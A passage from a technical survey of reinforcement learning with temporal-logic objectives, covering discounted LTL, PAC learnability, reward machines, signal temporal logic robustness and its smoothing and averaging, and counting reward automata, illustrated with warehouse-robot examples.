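because the inner operator has to survive the step, after which the outer one either expires or continues. With λ = 0.9, the robot scores 0.47 for "always eventually at the dock" without ever going there. The score approaches ½ as λ approaches 1, since the outer operator expires first about half the time. Raising only the outer operator's survival probability to 0.999 lowers the score to 0.009. A designer can therefore avoid the problem, but only by working through the construction to find out what a nested formula rewards.

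### Discounting without chance

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, leave chance out of the logic and compute the value directly. They argue that "near" and "far" are not two sharply separated categories, so a logic for the quality of a system needs values that fall gradually with delay. The designer chooses a discount function η, which can be any strictly decreasing function from the number of steps to the interval from 0 to 1, as long as it tends to 0. Examples are λⁱ and 1/(i + 1). The value of φ U ψ is then the largest value, over all i ≥ 0, of

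min(η(i) · (ψ at i), η(j) · (φ at j) for every j < i)

The ordinary operators remain available, so one formula can contain both discounted and undiscounted parts.

Alur and colleagues use a stricter version for learning. Every temporal operator, including X, has a discount factor λ below 1, and the discount is always exponential. For simple formulas the values are easy to state:

| Formula | Value of a run |
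|---|---|
| F p | λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does |
| G p | 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never does |
| X p | λ if p holds at step 1, otherwise 0 |
| F G p | the largest λⁿ(1 − λᵐ) over all stretches where p holds for m steps starting at step n |

The first two rows agree with GLTL. The nested formulas differ, and a robot that never visits its dock now scores 0 for G F *dock*.

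The last row shows that a discounted value can rank a run that violates the LTL formula above one that satisfies it. With λ = 0.99, a pendulum that swings up at step 20 and stays up forever satisfies F G *up* and scores 0.82. A pendulum that is up for the first 200 steps and then hangs down forever violates the formula but scores 0.87.

A logic that combines discounted and undiscounted operators can express properties that LTL cannot. Suppose G is undiscounted and F is discounted in G F *dock*. The value of a run then falls as the robot's longest wait between visits to the dock grows, and it is above 0 only if the waits have some upper bound, which the designer does not have to specify. Almagor and colleagues point out that the runs with a positive value do not form an omega-regular set, so no finite automaton can recognise them.

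### The four runs with a discount

For G ¬*hazard* ∧ F *goal* with λ = 0.9, the four warehouse runs have these values:

| Run | G ¬*hazard* | F *goal* | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: goal at step 3 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.86 |
| B: goal at step 40 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.51 |
| C: safe, never arrives | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D: hazard at step 2, never arrives | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

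Delay now affects the score, and A scores almost 50 times as much as B. But C and D tie at 0, because neither robot reaches the goal and the conjunction takes the minimum. The 10-centimetre margin in run B and the last metre in run C still have no effect, because the atoms can only be true or false.

Taking an average instead of a minimum would rank the runs A, B, C, D. But Almagor and colleagues prove that adding an averaging operator to discounted LTL makes it undecidable whether every run of a system reaches a given score. Without averaging, the problem is decidable, and for exponential discounts it is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary LTL. For example, with λ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.01, success after step 43 can't raise the score of F *goal* above the threshold, so an automaton only has to count that far.

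The undecidability proof uses the fact that λⁱ is different for every i. If a run has i steps labelled a followed by j steps labelled b, a formula with averages can have the value

½ − |λⁱ − λʲ| / 2

which is ½ if and only if i = j. Formulas can therefore compare lengths of any size. This is enough to describe the computations of a machine with two counters, and no algorithm can decide whether such a machine halts. A learning agent can still use averages, because it needs only approximate values and an average of two discounted formulas depends just as little on the distant future.

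### Why discounting restores the PAC guarantee

The two-environment example rules out PAC learning for LTL because the right action depends on an event of tiny probability. Discounting makes this event almost irrelevant. With λ = 0.99, if repeating an action has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving a safe state at each step, the expected value of G *safe* is about 0.9999999, compared with 1 for an action that never leaves. A learner that has seen no difference between the two actions can choose either and lose at most about a ten-millionth in expected value. Discounted LTL therefore cannot separate "never" from "almost never" as sharply as LTL can.

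Alur and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists for every formula in which all temporal operators have a discount factor below 1. Let λ be the largest factor in the formula. Two runs that agree up to step T differ in value by at most λᵀ, so the first

T ≥ log ε / log λ

steps determine the value to within ε. For ε = 0.01, T is 44 if λ = 0.9 and 459 if λ = 0.99. Neither number depends on the transition probabilities. The algorithm treats the task as one of T steps, adds the history of labels to the agent's state, and pays the formula's value as a single reward at the end. An existing PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length can then learn a policy within 2ε of the optimum.

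This construction proves that learning is possible but is far too large to use. Two atoms give four possible labels at each step, so there are up to about 3 × 10²⁶ histories of 44 steps. The paper's definition of PAC learning also allows the bound to be any function of the sizes and tolerances, whereas the impossibility theorem for LTL used a definition with polynomial bounds. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* also drops the polynomial requirement. It proves that GLTL is PAC-learnable. GLTL's inventors had supported this only by showing that small errors in the transition probabilities have a limited effect in an example.

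### How much the best policy must remember

Discounting can turn a contradiction into a problem of timing. The formula G p ∧ F ¬p ("always p and eventually not p") is false of every run in LTL. With discounting, Alur and colleagues show that an agent can partly satisfy both halves by keeping p true for k steps and then switching. The value is

min(1 − λᵏ, λᵏ)

and it is highest when λᵏ is close to ½. For λ = 0.99, the best switch comes at step 69, with a value just below 0.5. The agent has to count the steps, although the environment has only two states. With λ = 0.999, it has to count to 693.

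When a formula contains different discount factors, no finite memory may be enough. Consider a robot that waits at a gate for a random number of steps k₀. Once the gate opens, it can stay in a room for k₁ steps of its choice before moving permanently to the dock. The formula is F G *room* ∧ F *dock*, where the first F has the discount factor λ₁ = 0.9 and the other two operators have λ₂ = 0.99. The value of a run is

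min(0.9^k₀ · (1 − 0.99^k₁), 0.99^(k₀ + k₁))

A longer stay in the room raises the first number and lowers the second, so the best stay makes them about equal:

| Steps spent at the gate | Best number of steps in the room (about) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69 |
| 10 | 127 |
| 50 | 475 |
| 100 | 948 |

The longer the robot waited, the longer it should stay. The wait can be any length, so the robot needs a counter with no upper limit. Alur and colleagues use this to prove that every policy with finite memory can fall short of the optimum. The designer can make the shortfall as small as they like, because after enough steps the discounted values are negligible and the robot can stop counting.

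The paper left open how to compute an exactly optimal policy for mixed discount factors when the transition probabilities are known, and this planning problem still appears to be open in late 2026. A policy within ε of the optimum is computable, because the T-step construction also works with known probabilities.

Other exact questions about discounting have proved just as difficult. In *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) discuss the problem of deciding whether some infinite sequence of numbers from a finite set has a discounted sum exactly equal to a given target. Nobody knows an algorithm for it, and several open problems about MDPs are at least as hard. They solve a version in which a Markov chain generates the sequence and the task is to compute the probability that the sum hits the target. They also found an MDP in which a policy with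 infinite memory hits the target with probability 1, while every policy with finite memory hits it with probability 0. Planning for discounted LTL is a different problem, but it also involves exact discounted values and unlimited memory.

### One discount factor gives a reward machine

If all the operators share one discount factor, finite memory is enough. Alur and colleagues construct a reward machine whose discounted sum of rewards equals the formula's value on every run. They build it from the inside of the formula outwards, keeping every reward between 0 and 1 − λ:

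- For an atom p, the machine pays 1 − λ at every step if p holds at step 0, which adds up to 1, and otherwise pays nothing.
- For ¬φ, it replaces each reward c in the machine for φ with (1 − λ) − c.
- For X φ, it pays nothing at the first step and then starts the machine for φ. The delay multiplies the total by λ.
- For φ ∨ ψ, it runs both machines and pays whatever keeps the total equal to the larger of the two. After n steps, no machine can earn more than another λⁿ. Once one machine is ahead by that much, the other can't catch up and the combined machine drops it.
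- For F φ, it starts a new copy of the machine for φ at every step and pays according to the best copy. It drops copies that are too far behind, and stops starting new ones when they could no longer catch up.

The construction for U combines the last two ideas, with one comparison for the minimum inside another for the maximum.

The machine has to store how far one total is ahead of the other, which it records as the difference divided by λⁿ. This stored difference takes only finitely many values because, within any loop of a component machine, the rewards are either all 0 or all 1 − λ. The difference therefore either stays constant or moves steadily until one component can no longer affect the result. With two discount factors, no single scale works for both parts of the formula, and the memory can grow without limit, as the example of the robot at the gate shows.

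With λ = 0.9, the reward for F *goal* is 0 before the robot arrives and 0.1 per step from then on. The reward for G ¬*hazard* is 0.1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterwards.

No translation of LTL into discounted rewards can preserve the optimal policies in every environment without knowledge of the transition probabilities, because the right parameters depend on them. With a discounted formula, the total reward equals the formula's value on each run, so the translation is exact in every environment and standard algorithms for discounted rewards apply. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the discounted formula is a different objective from the LTL formula. The translation doesn't make rewards less sparse, because a robot looking for its goal still earns nothing from F *goal* until it gets there.

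*Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) used approximation for an earlier version of the logic. For any formula and any ε, it constructs an automaton that gives each run a value at most ε below the formula's value on that run.

### Violations that hardly count

The discount that makes learning possible also makes late accidents cheap. With λ = 0.99, a robot that first enters the hazard at step 1,000 scores 0.99996 for G ¬*hazard*, and a robot that never enters it scores 1. Raising λ makes the later accident count for more, but lengthens the horizon that the learner has to consider:

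| Discount factor | Delay that halves the value of success | Steps that fix the value to within 0.01 | Value of G ¬*hazard* if the robot enters at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 | 44 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | about 69 | 459 | 0.99996 |
| 0.999 | about 693 | 4,603 | 0.63 |
| 0.9999 | about 6,931 | 46,050 | 0.10 |

A robot that makes one decision per second takes 28,800 steps in an eight-hour shift. If an accident at the end of the shift must count at least half as much as one at the start, λ must be at least 0.999976. The horizon for a tolerance of 0.01 is then about 191,000 steps.

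In a conjunction, the hazard can stop affecting the score. Suppose λ = 0.9 and the robot has neither reached the goal nor entered the hazard during its first seven steps. From then on, G ¬*hazard* is worth at least 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52, and F *goal* is worth at most 0.9⁷ = 0.48. The conjunction takes the minimum of the two, which is now always the value of F *goal*, so the reward machine stops tracking the safety requirement. A robot that avoids the hazard and reaches the goal at step 40 scores 0.015, while one that cuts through the hazard and arrives at step 20 scores 0.12, even though the LTL formula gives the second route a value of 0.

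In the logic of Almagor and colleagues, the designer can discount F but not G. The value is then 0.9ⁿ for a robot that arrives at step n and never enters the hazard, and 0 for any robot that enters it. But this makes PAC learning impossible again, because a tiny probability of an accident at each step can decide whether the value eventually falls to 0.

For tasks that end, it is better to write the requirement as ¬*hazard* U *goal* and discount the U. The value is 0 if the robot enters the hazard at any time before reaching the goal, and λⁿ if it arrives safely at step n. The PAC guarantee still holds because the whole formula is discounted. The formula does not restrict the robot after it arrives, so it does not suit a robot that has to stay safe indefinitely.

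Even this formula trades safety for speed. Suppose the wide route to the goal is safe with probability 0.99 and the narrow one with probability 0.8. With λ = 0.9, the wide route has the higher expected value only if it is at most two steps longer. With λ = 0.99, it can be up to 21 steps longer. By choosing λ, the designer decides how much delay is acceptable to reduce the risk of an accident, perhaps without noticing.

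### Discounting as a preference about time

The best defence of these rankings is that delay matters. A server that answers a request after an hour is worse than one that answers immediately, and an unavoidable failure is usually better late than early. On this view, discounting corrects a flaw in LTL, which treats arrival at step 40 and at step 4,000 as equally good.

GLTL's random expiry makes the defence more precise. Suppose the robot has a 1 percent chance of retiring at each step. Then 0.99ⁿ is the probability that it is still working at step n, and an accident due at step 1,000 would happen to only about one robot in 23,000. A score of 0.99996 is correct in that case, but it is misleading if the robot will certainly still be running at step 1,000 and the designer chose λ = 0.99 only to make learning manageable.

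In many tasks, no single λ suits both the goal and the safety requirement. A customer may lose interest in a delivery after a few minutes, while a collision with a worker is equally bad in the morning and in the afternoon. Separate discount factors can express this difference, but they may require infinite memory, and a safety factor very close to 1 brings back the long horizon. Almagor and colleagues also allow discounts that tend to a value above 0 and slower discounts such as 1/(i + 1), under which a violation at step 1,000 leaves a value of 0.999. The single-factor reward machine covers only exponential discounts.

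A discounted formula is also less independent of the environment than GLTL's inventors hoped. For F *goal*, the policy Wait, which has a chance ε of success at each step, has a higher value than Gamble only if

λ > 1/(1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01, λ has to be above about 0.9901. This is not a problem if the designer wants Gamble's quick but unreliable attempt. But a designer who chose the formula to mean "reach the goal as reliably as possible" needs to know ε to set λ, as with the discounted translations of LTL.

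Some experimental evidence counts against discounting for tasks without an end. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* reports that a method based on average rewards was more effective than methods based on discounting on several benchmarks where the agent acts without resets. The specifications were "absolute liveness" properties such as G F *dock*, which stay true whatever finite sequence of steps comes first, so the agent can always make up for early mistakes. The result concerns discounting as a way to learn true-or-false objectives, so it does not count against a discounted formula whose designer prefers earlier success.

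## Rewards from the margin of success or failure

Discounting distinguishes run A from run B by arrival time but not by how closely they pass the hazard, because the atoms are still only true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004 for monitoring physical signals, uses inequalities as atoms and puts time limits on its temporal operators. Each run has a number called its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it.

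### Calculating robustness

An STL atom has the form h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the current state and h is a function that the designer chooses. For the warehouse robot, let h be its distance from the hazard zone in metres, counted as negative inside the zone. Let g be its depth inside the goal region, counted as negative outside. F[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some time between a and b from now, and G and U take limits in the same way. With a limit of 100 steps, the warehouse task is

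G[0,100] (h ≥ 0) ∧ F[0,100] (g ≥ 0)

The robustness of a formula follows from the robustness of its parts:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | the value of h at time t |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest robustness of φ at any time from t + a to t + b |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest robustness of φ at any time from t + a to t + b |
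| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest value, over all t′ from t + a to t + b, of min(ψ at t′, φ at every time from t to t′) |

The minimum and maximum work as in LTL[F], but on an unlimited scale where the boundary between failure and success is always 0. The four warehouse runs score as follows:

| Run | Smallest h | Largest g | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
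| C | 1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D | −0.3 | −4 | −4 |

Most people would rank the runs in this order. But A's speed is not why it scores higher than B, since its robustness would still be 0.5 if it reached the goal at step 99 instead of step 3. If it arrived at step 101, it would fail, and its score would depend on how close it had come by step 100.

Soundness means that the sign of the number gives the true-or-false verdict, though a value of exactly 0 is borderline. The size of the number also matters, because a run with robustness ε still satisfies the formula after any disturbance smaller than ε, as *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) explains. Run B would still succeed if the robot's position shifted by less than 10 centimetres at any or all of the steps.

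Their example of a nested formula is a patrol along a line, in which the agent must visit two regions every 3 minutes during a 10-minute mission:

G[0,7] ( F[0,3] (5 < s < 6) ∧ F[0,3] (1 < s < 2) )

One run has a robustness of 0.35, which means that in every three-minute window the agent gets at least 0.35 units inside each region. Another has a robustness of −1 because, in its worst window, the agent stays at least 1 unit away from one of the regions. The formula's time limits add up to 7 + 3 = 10 minutes, so nothing after that affects the score. For the same reason, every STL formula with finite time limits is finitary when time runs in steps, and the impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues does not apply to it.

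### Q-learning with a stored history

Robustness depends on the history of the run, which is an obstacle for Q-learning. Aksaray and colleagues therefore add recent history to the state. For a formula F[0,T] φ or G[0,T] φ, the agent stores just enough past positions to evaluate φ.

Storing past positions works for short histories. In the patrol test on a grid of 16 cells, the formula φ covered two steps, so the agent stored three positions and had 676 possible states. With the same moves and a φ that covered ten steps, it would have about 3.3 billion possible states.

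The other obstacle is that Q-learning maximizes a sum, while robustness is a maximum or a minimum over time. A smooth formula called log-sum-exp can approximate the maximum:

(1/β) · log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

The result is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β. For 100 steps and β = 50, the error is at most about 0.09. Reversing the signs gives an approximate minimum with the same error bound. Aksaray and colleagues then drop the logarithm, because taking it does not change which of two sums is larger. At each step the agent receives e^(βr) for an F formula and −e^(−βr) for a G formula, where r is the robustness of φ on the stored history.

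Dropping the logarithm is safe only if nothing is random, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. Take an F formula with β = 50. One action always gives a margin of 0.5, and another gives a margin of 1 with probability 0.01 and −1 otherwise. The expected rewards per step are about 7 × 10¹⁰ and 5 × 10¹⁹, so the agent prefers the second action, which fails 99 times in 100. The paper's theorem, which puts the learned policy within (log n)/β of the best expected robustness, therefore fails in random environments. For G formulas, the reward makes the agent too cautious, because a small chance of a bad violation outweighs everything else.

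The patrol is a G formula, and the method did well on it. After 2,000 training episodes, a policy trained on margins satisfied the formula with probability 0.936, compared with 0.732 for a policy trained only on whether φ held at each step. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, had found a larger gap on a similar patrol with a different version of Q-learning. After 1,200 episodes, the policy trained on robustness always satisfied the formula, and the policy trained on satisfaction never did.

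Both papers explain the gap by partial credit. A run that almost completes the patrol has a less negative score than one that doesn't attempt it, so the learner can improve even from failed runs. With unlimited training, maximizing the satisfaction probability directly would do at least as well on that measure, so the experiments show faster learning, not a better objective. Jones and colleagues add that if a formula is impossible to satisfy, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0, but expected robustness is still highest for the policy that comes closest to satisfying it.

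### Truncated LTL and the toaster

Li and colleagues, whose simulated arm had to reach a goal among obstacles, saw STL's compulsory time limits as a drawback. To have a robot put a beer in the fridge, a designer would have to set time limits for opening the door, placing the bottle and closing the door. If a limit is too tight for the hardware, the robot fails at a task it could have done. Their truncated LTL (TLTL) applies robustness to finite runs of any length and makes time limits optional.

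The agent receives the robustness of the whole run as a single reward at the end. In the simplest arm task, the formula required the arm to reach the goal and stay there without touching an obstacle. Once a search had found good weights for the hand-written distance reward, it worked about as well as robustness. A harder task required the arm to visit three goals in a fixed order without returning to any of them. Robustness did considerably better on this task, and a reward of fixed points for goals and collisions failed to produce a useful policy. However, success was measured by TLTL robustness, which favours the method trained on it.

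They also trained a physical Baxter robot to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula had four parts:

- never hit the table or the toaster
- eventually reach the slot
- keep the gripper closed until reaching the slot
- keep the gripper open from the next step on

Training took 80 rounds of 10 attempts. Each attempt lasted about six seconds, for a total of roughly 80 minutes of movement. The resulting policy succeeded in all 10 test trials. A hand-written reward with three weights failed because the robot did not learn when to open the gripper. Better weights might have worked, but an exhaustive search on a physical robot was not feasible. The formula avoided this search because it had no weights, although its atoms still needed a common scale.

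### Rewards before the run is over

Robustness at the end of a run is still a sparse reward. One remedy is to evaluate the run so far, by computing an interval that must contain the final robustness. If the closest the robot has come to its goal is 3 metres, the final value of F (g ≥ 0) is at least −3. If it has passed 0.4 metres from the hazard, the final value of G (h ≥ 0) is at most 0.4.

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) warn that for long formulas, intermediate values of the margin are a poor guide to the final result. They therefore use short STL formulas only to detect the events that a reward machine takes as input.

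In one test, a cart with a pole balanced on it had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. It received 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 for each step in B. Some policies stopped at A and collected 2 points per step. The researchers described this behaviour with the formula

F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)

which is true if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. When a second reward machine ended the episode as soon as this formula became true, all ten training attempts reached a total reward of about 3,000. Without it, some remained at about 800.

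The same paper reports a large gain on a 12 × 12 grid where the agent has to pick up a key and open a door. The average reward was 0.979, compared with 0.197 for an agent rewarded only for opening the door. An average of 0.197 is what you would get if one training attempt in five succeeded. But the formulas in this test concerned yes-or-no facts, such as having the key, so the gain came from rewarding and remembering the intermediate stage, not from margins.

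Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, instead fill in the times that a formula leaves open. The formula F[0,160] A ∧ F[0,160] B requires visits to two regions, at any time up to step 160 and in either order. Their method proposes specific times, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120, which turns the formula into a sequence of goals. The agent then receives rewards for approaching the current goal and for completing each one, and penalties for violations. The method also uses the learner's own estimate of future reward to choose between possible schedules.

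They measured the contribution of each kind of reward on ten formulas for a point moving in a plane:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| robustness at the end only | 11.73% |
| robustness and a penalty for violations | 46.85% |
| robustness, penalty and distance to the current goal | 84.59% |
| full method | 88.99% |

The agent's state included the time and its progress through the goals in all four cases, so the low figure in the first row was due to the sparse reward, not missing memory. On harder systems, the full method satisfied 86.46 percent of tasks with a simulated quadrotor and 61.57 percent with a four-legged robot, while most other methods stayed below 10 percent. The history-based method of Aksaray and colleagues came close on the moving point, with 84.11 percent against 87.53, but did much worse than the full method elsewhere. TGPO does not cover formulas with "or" or "always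 eventually", and Meng and colleagues tested it with at most five open times.

A September 2026 method removes the need for memory by planning further ahead. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, start from a "tube", a region that moves and changes size over time, such that every run that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube, the reward at each step is

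k · (radius − distance from the centre)

The agent only needs to know its position and the time. But another program must first construct the tube, which commits the robot to one way of completing the task. A robot that satisfies the formula by a different route loses reward for leaving the tube. A high total reward can also hide a brief exit. With k = 1, a robot that spends 99 steps half a metre inside the tube and one step a metre outside earns 48.5. One that stays 0.4 metres inside for all 100 steps earns 40, although only the second is certain to satisfy the formula.

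### One moment decides the score

Like the minimum in LTL[F], robustness depends on only one margin, out of about 200 in a 100-step run of the warehouse task. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. When several margins tie for the lowest, improving only one of them doesn't change the robustness, so a learner that tries small variations can't tell that it has made progress. Gradient-based methods have the same difficulty, because the gradient is zero with respect to every moment except the one that decides the score.

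Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because the minimum directs the agent's effort to whatever currently limits the result. This works well if the agent can improve that one thing separately, but not if it has to improve several things at once.

Log-sum-exp gives steps other than the closest approach some influence on the score. With β = 50, a step on which the robot is 10 centimetres further from the hazard than at its closest approach has 0.7 percent as much influence as the closest step. With β = 10, it has 37 percent as much, but the error over 100 steps can reach 0.46 metres. The smoothed value is then no longer sound, because a run that stays 0.1 metres from the hazard throughout would receive a negative score. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) still proves that smoothed robustness can provide guarantees similar to those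 of the original, and reports a significant speedup in learning.

Averages can spread the influence without giving up soundness. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) replaces the minimum with two kinds of mean. Leaving out the normalization, if all n margins are positive the score is

((1 + ρ₁)(1 + ρ₂) … (1 + ρₙ))^(1/n) − 1

Otherwise the score is the ordinary average of the margins, with every positive margin counted as 0. If five requirements each have a margin of 1, the score is 1. If four of the margins rise to 10, the score rises to 6.8, while the minimum remains 1. For the two requirements of the warehouse task, the four runs score 1.12, 0.28, −0.5 and −2.15. Their order is unchanged, but A's wide clearance now counts toward its score. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the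 idea to signals in continuous time.

Varnai and Dimarogonas find that averaging, by rewarding every partial improvement, can leave a learner stuck at a poor solution in more complex tasks. They also prove that no replacement for the minimum can have three desirable properties at once. If A(x, y) is the combined score for two margins, the properties are that A is sound, that A(x, x) = x, and that the slopes of A change continuously.

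1. If x = 0 and y is positive, the score has to change sign as x passes through 0, so A(0, y) = 0 for every positive y.
2. Starting from two margins of 0, raising y alone therefore has no effect, and neither does raising x alone. Both slopes are 0 at that point.
3. With continuous slopes, raising both margins to a tiny ε would then leave the score practically at 0. But A(ε, ε) should be ε.

Varnai and Dimarogonas respond by requiring the score to be smooth only where a single margin is lowest. They designed a new family of scores to meet this requirement, which sped up learning in their simulations.

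Averaging can also lower the reward for arriving late. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) adds temporal operators that average over all the deadlines in an interval instead of using only the last one. Suppose the robot scores 0 for each deadline it misses and 0.5, its depth in the goal region, for each deadline it meets. Averaged over deadlines from 0 to 100, "eventually at the goal" scores about 0.49 for run A, which arrives at step 3, and 0.30 for run B, which arrives at step 40.

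### Metres against other units

The minimum compares numbers regardless of their units. In the toaster task, the gripper's opening was measured on a scale from 0 to 100, while its distance from the slot was a fraction of a metre. Without a correction, a gripper 20 units from fully open would have outweighed any error in distance. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper values by hand and left automatic scaling for future work.

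Multiplying an atom by a positive number never changes its sign, so every run that satisfies the formula still scores above every run that violates it, whatever the scale. But the order within each group can change. Suppose run E reaches the goal but enters the hazard zone by 0.3 metres on the way. Its robustness is −0.3, so it ranks above run C, which stays safe but stops a metre short of the goal. If the designer multiplies the hazard distance by 10, E scores −3 and falls below C. So the designer must still decide how bad a collision is compared with an unfinished delivery, much as when choosing the weights in a hand-written reward.

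Another problem with averages is that the arithmetic-geometric mean's ranking can depend on the unit, even when all margins are distances. Margins of 0.5 and 1.7 metres score 1.01, slightly more than two margins of 1 metre, which score 1. In centimetres, the same pairs score 92 and 100, which reverses the order. The plain minimum gives the same ranking in either unit.

The score includes no quantity measured in seconds unless the designer adds one. Separate measures of "time robustness" record how well a run meets its timing requirements. Combining these with distances again requires an exchange rate, in this case between metres and seconds.

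### High averages and frequent failures

Soundness holds for each run but not for the average over runs, so expected robustness can rank policies wrongly, as averages of graded truth values can. Suppose one policy has a robustness of +10 or −1 with equal probability, and another always has +0.1. Their averages are 4.5 and 0.1, so the agent chooses the first policy, even though it violates the formula half the time and the second never does.

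Jones and colleagues argue that the two objectives agree in certain environments. Their main assumption is that robustness does not fall as the agent moves closer to the satisfying states or deeper into them. But the gamble can meet their assumptions. Suppose the certain option leads to a shallow goal area with a margin of 0.1, while the other leads with equal chance to a dead end with a margin of −1 or to the edge of a deep goal area, from which the robot can continue to a margin of 10. The gamble still has the higher expected robustness, so the proposition is wrong as stated. In the proof, the probability of success rises while the average margins of successes and failures stay fixed, but a change of policy can alter all three.

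Capping the margins reduces the problem. If no run can score above 0.2, the gamble averages −0.4, which is worse than the certain 0.1. But a cap also removes the incentive to widen the margin beyond it, and a policy that fails rarely and slightly can still have a higher average than one that always succeeds.

*Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) argues for using probabilities directly when a robot knows the positions of its targets only as probability distributions. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, August 2026) also makes the satisfaction probability the main objective, and uses margins only to soften the atoms. It treats each measurement as if it contained random noise, so an atom with margin z counts as true with a probability that rises with z. One of its functions for this probability is 0.5 + z, cut off at 0 and 1. With this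 function and a formula that has a single atom, the gamble scores 0.5 and the certain margin of +0.1 scores 0.6, so the certain margin correctly ranks higher.

Whether the gamble or the certain option ranks higher depends on how much noise the designer assumes. With the wider curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the gamble is worth 0.63 and the certain option 0.52. Even with the first curve, a policy that succeeds by a wide margin in 90 percent of runs is worth 0.9, more than a policy that always succeeds with a margin of 0.1.

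To handle time limits, the method translates the formula into an automaton with clocks. For a rule such as "return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit", it starts a clock at each visit. The agent's state includes the list of running clocks instead of the full history. The rewards follow the two-discount rule from 2019, and a policy with an expected return of 1 provably satisfies the formula with probability 1.

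This guarantee is narrow, because a return of 1 requires the full reward at every step from the beginning, which is impossible if the robot first has to travel to its goal. The machine also divides its reward between the branches of a conjunction, so a run that fulfils only one of two branches can earn about half the reward while violating the formula.

The experiments, run in five simulated environments, are more encouraging. An agent had to reach a region on one side and then one on the other without leaving a safe range, and a harder version added the 30-step time limit. At every step, the competing methods received the robustness of the run so far as a reward. They also used either the last 5, 50 or 500 observations or a neural network with memory. Without the time limit, the reward machine satisfied the formula more often than these methods in four environments, and they were competitive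 in the fifth. With the limit, the competing methods did much worse, while the reward machine satisfied the formula at or near the best possible rate.

A version of the machine with true-or-false atoms satisfied the formulas about as often, but usually by smaller margins. This suggests that the structured memory and rewards accounted for most of the success, and that the graded atoms made the behaviour safer. The comparison does not show how well expected robustness would have worked as an objective, because the sum of the robustness values at each step differs from the robustness of the finished run.

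A designer who cares about both reliability and margins can also maximize expected robustness only among policies that satisfy the formula with a probability of at least, say, 0.95. This constraint excludes the gamble, however large its best outcome. If no policy meets this threshold, the designer has to lower it or change the task.

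## Counting, data and several goals at once

Suppose a robot loads parcels at a depot and has to deliver exactly as many as it picked up. If the number of parcels has no limit, neither an LTL formula nor a reward machine can express this task. Researchers have therefore extended reward machines with memory for numbers and data. Other tasks have several goals, and the designer has to decide how to rank them.

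### A machine that counts parcels

A finite machine fails at the parcel task because it runs out of states. If it has n states, at least two of the loads from 1 to n + 1 parcels, say i and j with i < j, must leave it in the same state. After i deliveries, the robot that loaded i parcels has finished and the robot that loaded j has not. But the machine has read the same deliveries from the same state, so its output must be the same for both robots.

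Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, add one or more counters to a reward machine. Each transition can add a fixed whole number to a counter or subtract one from it, and can depend on whether the counter is zero. The parcel task needs one counter and two working states:

| State | Event | Counter | Change | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loading | pick-up | any | +1 | loading | 0 |
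| loading | robot leaves the depot | above 0 | none | delivering | 0 |
| delivering | delivery | above 0 | −1 | delivering | 0 |
| delivering | pick-up | above 0 | none | failed | 0 |
| delivering | no event needed | 0 | none | done | 1 |

With three parcels, the counter rises to 3 at the depot and falls back to 0 during the delivery round, and the machine gives a reward of 1. The reward is the same for a single parcel, so a robot that can choose its load will take only one. In the tests by Bester and colleagues, the environment sets the number to be counted. The agent moves on a grid where the letter A turns into B after N visits, and it later has to visit another letter exactly N times.

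### What counters cost

The agent has to observe the counter, so each counter value adds a copy of the environment to the learning problem. On a grid of 25 cells with episodes of 100 steps, the two working states and one counter give about 5,000 combinations. A second counter raises this to about 500,000. An ordinary reward machine with one state for each possible count would be longer to write, but the learning problem would be the same size.

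With two counters, the machine can simulate any computer program. No algorithm can then decide in general whether some sequence of events earns the reward, although the question is decidable with one counter or when episodes have limited length. The numeric reward machines in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) avoid the problem by allowing only discrete variables with finite bounds, so an equivalent ordinary reward machine always exists.

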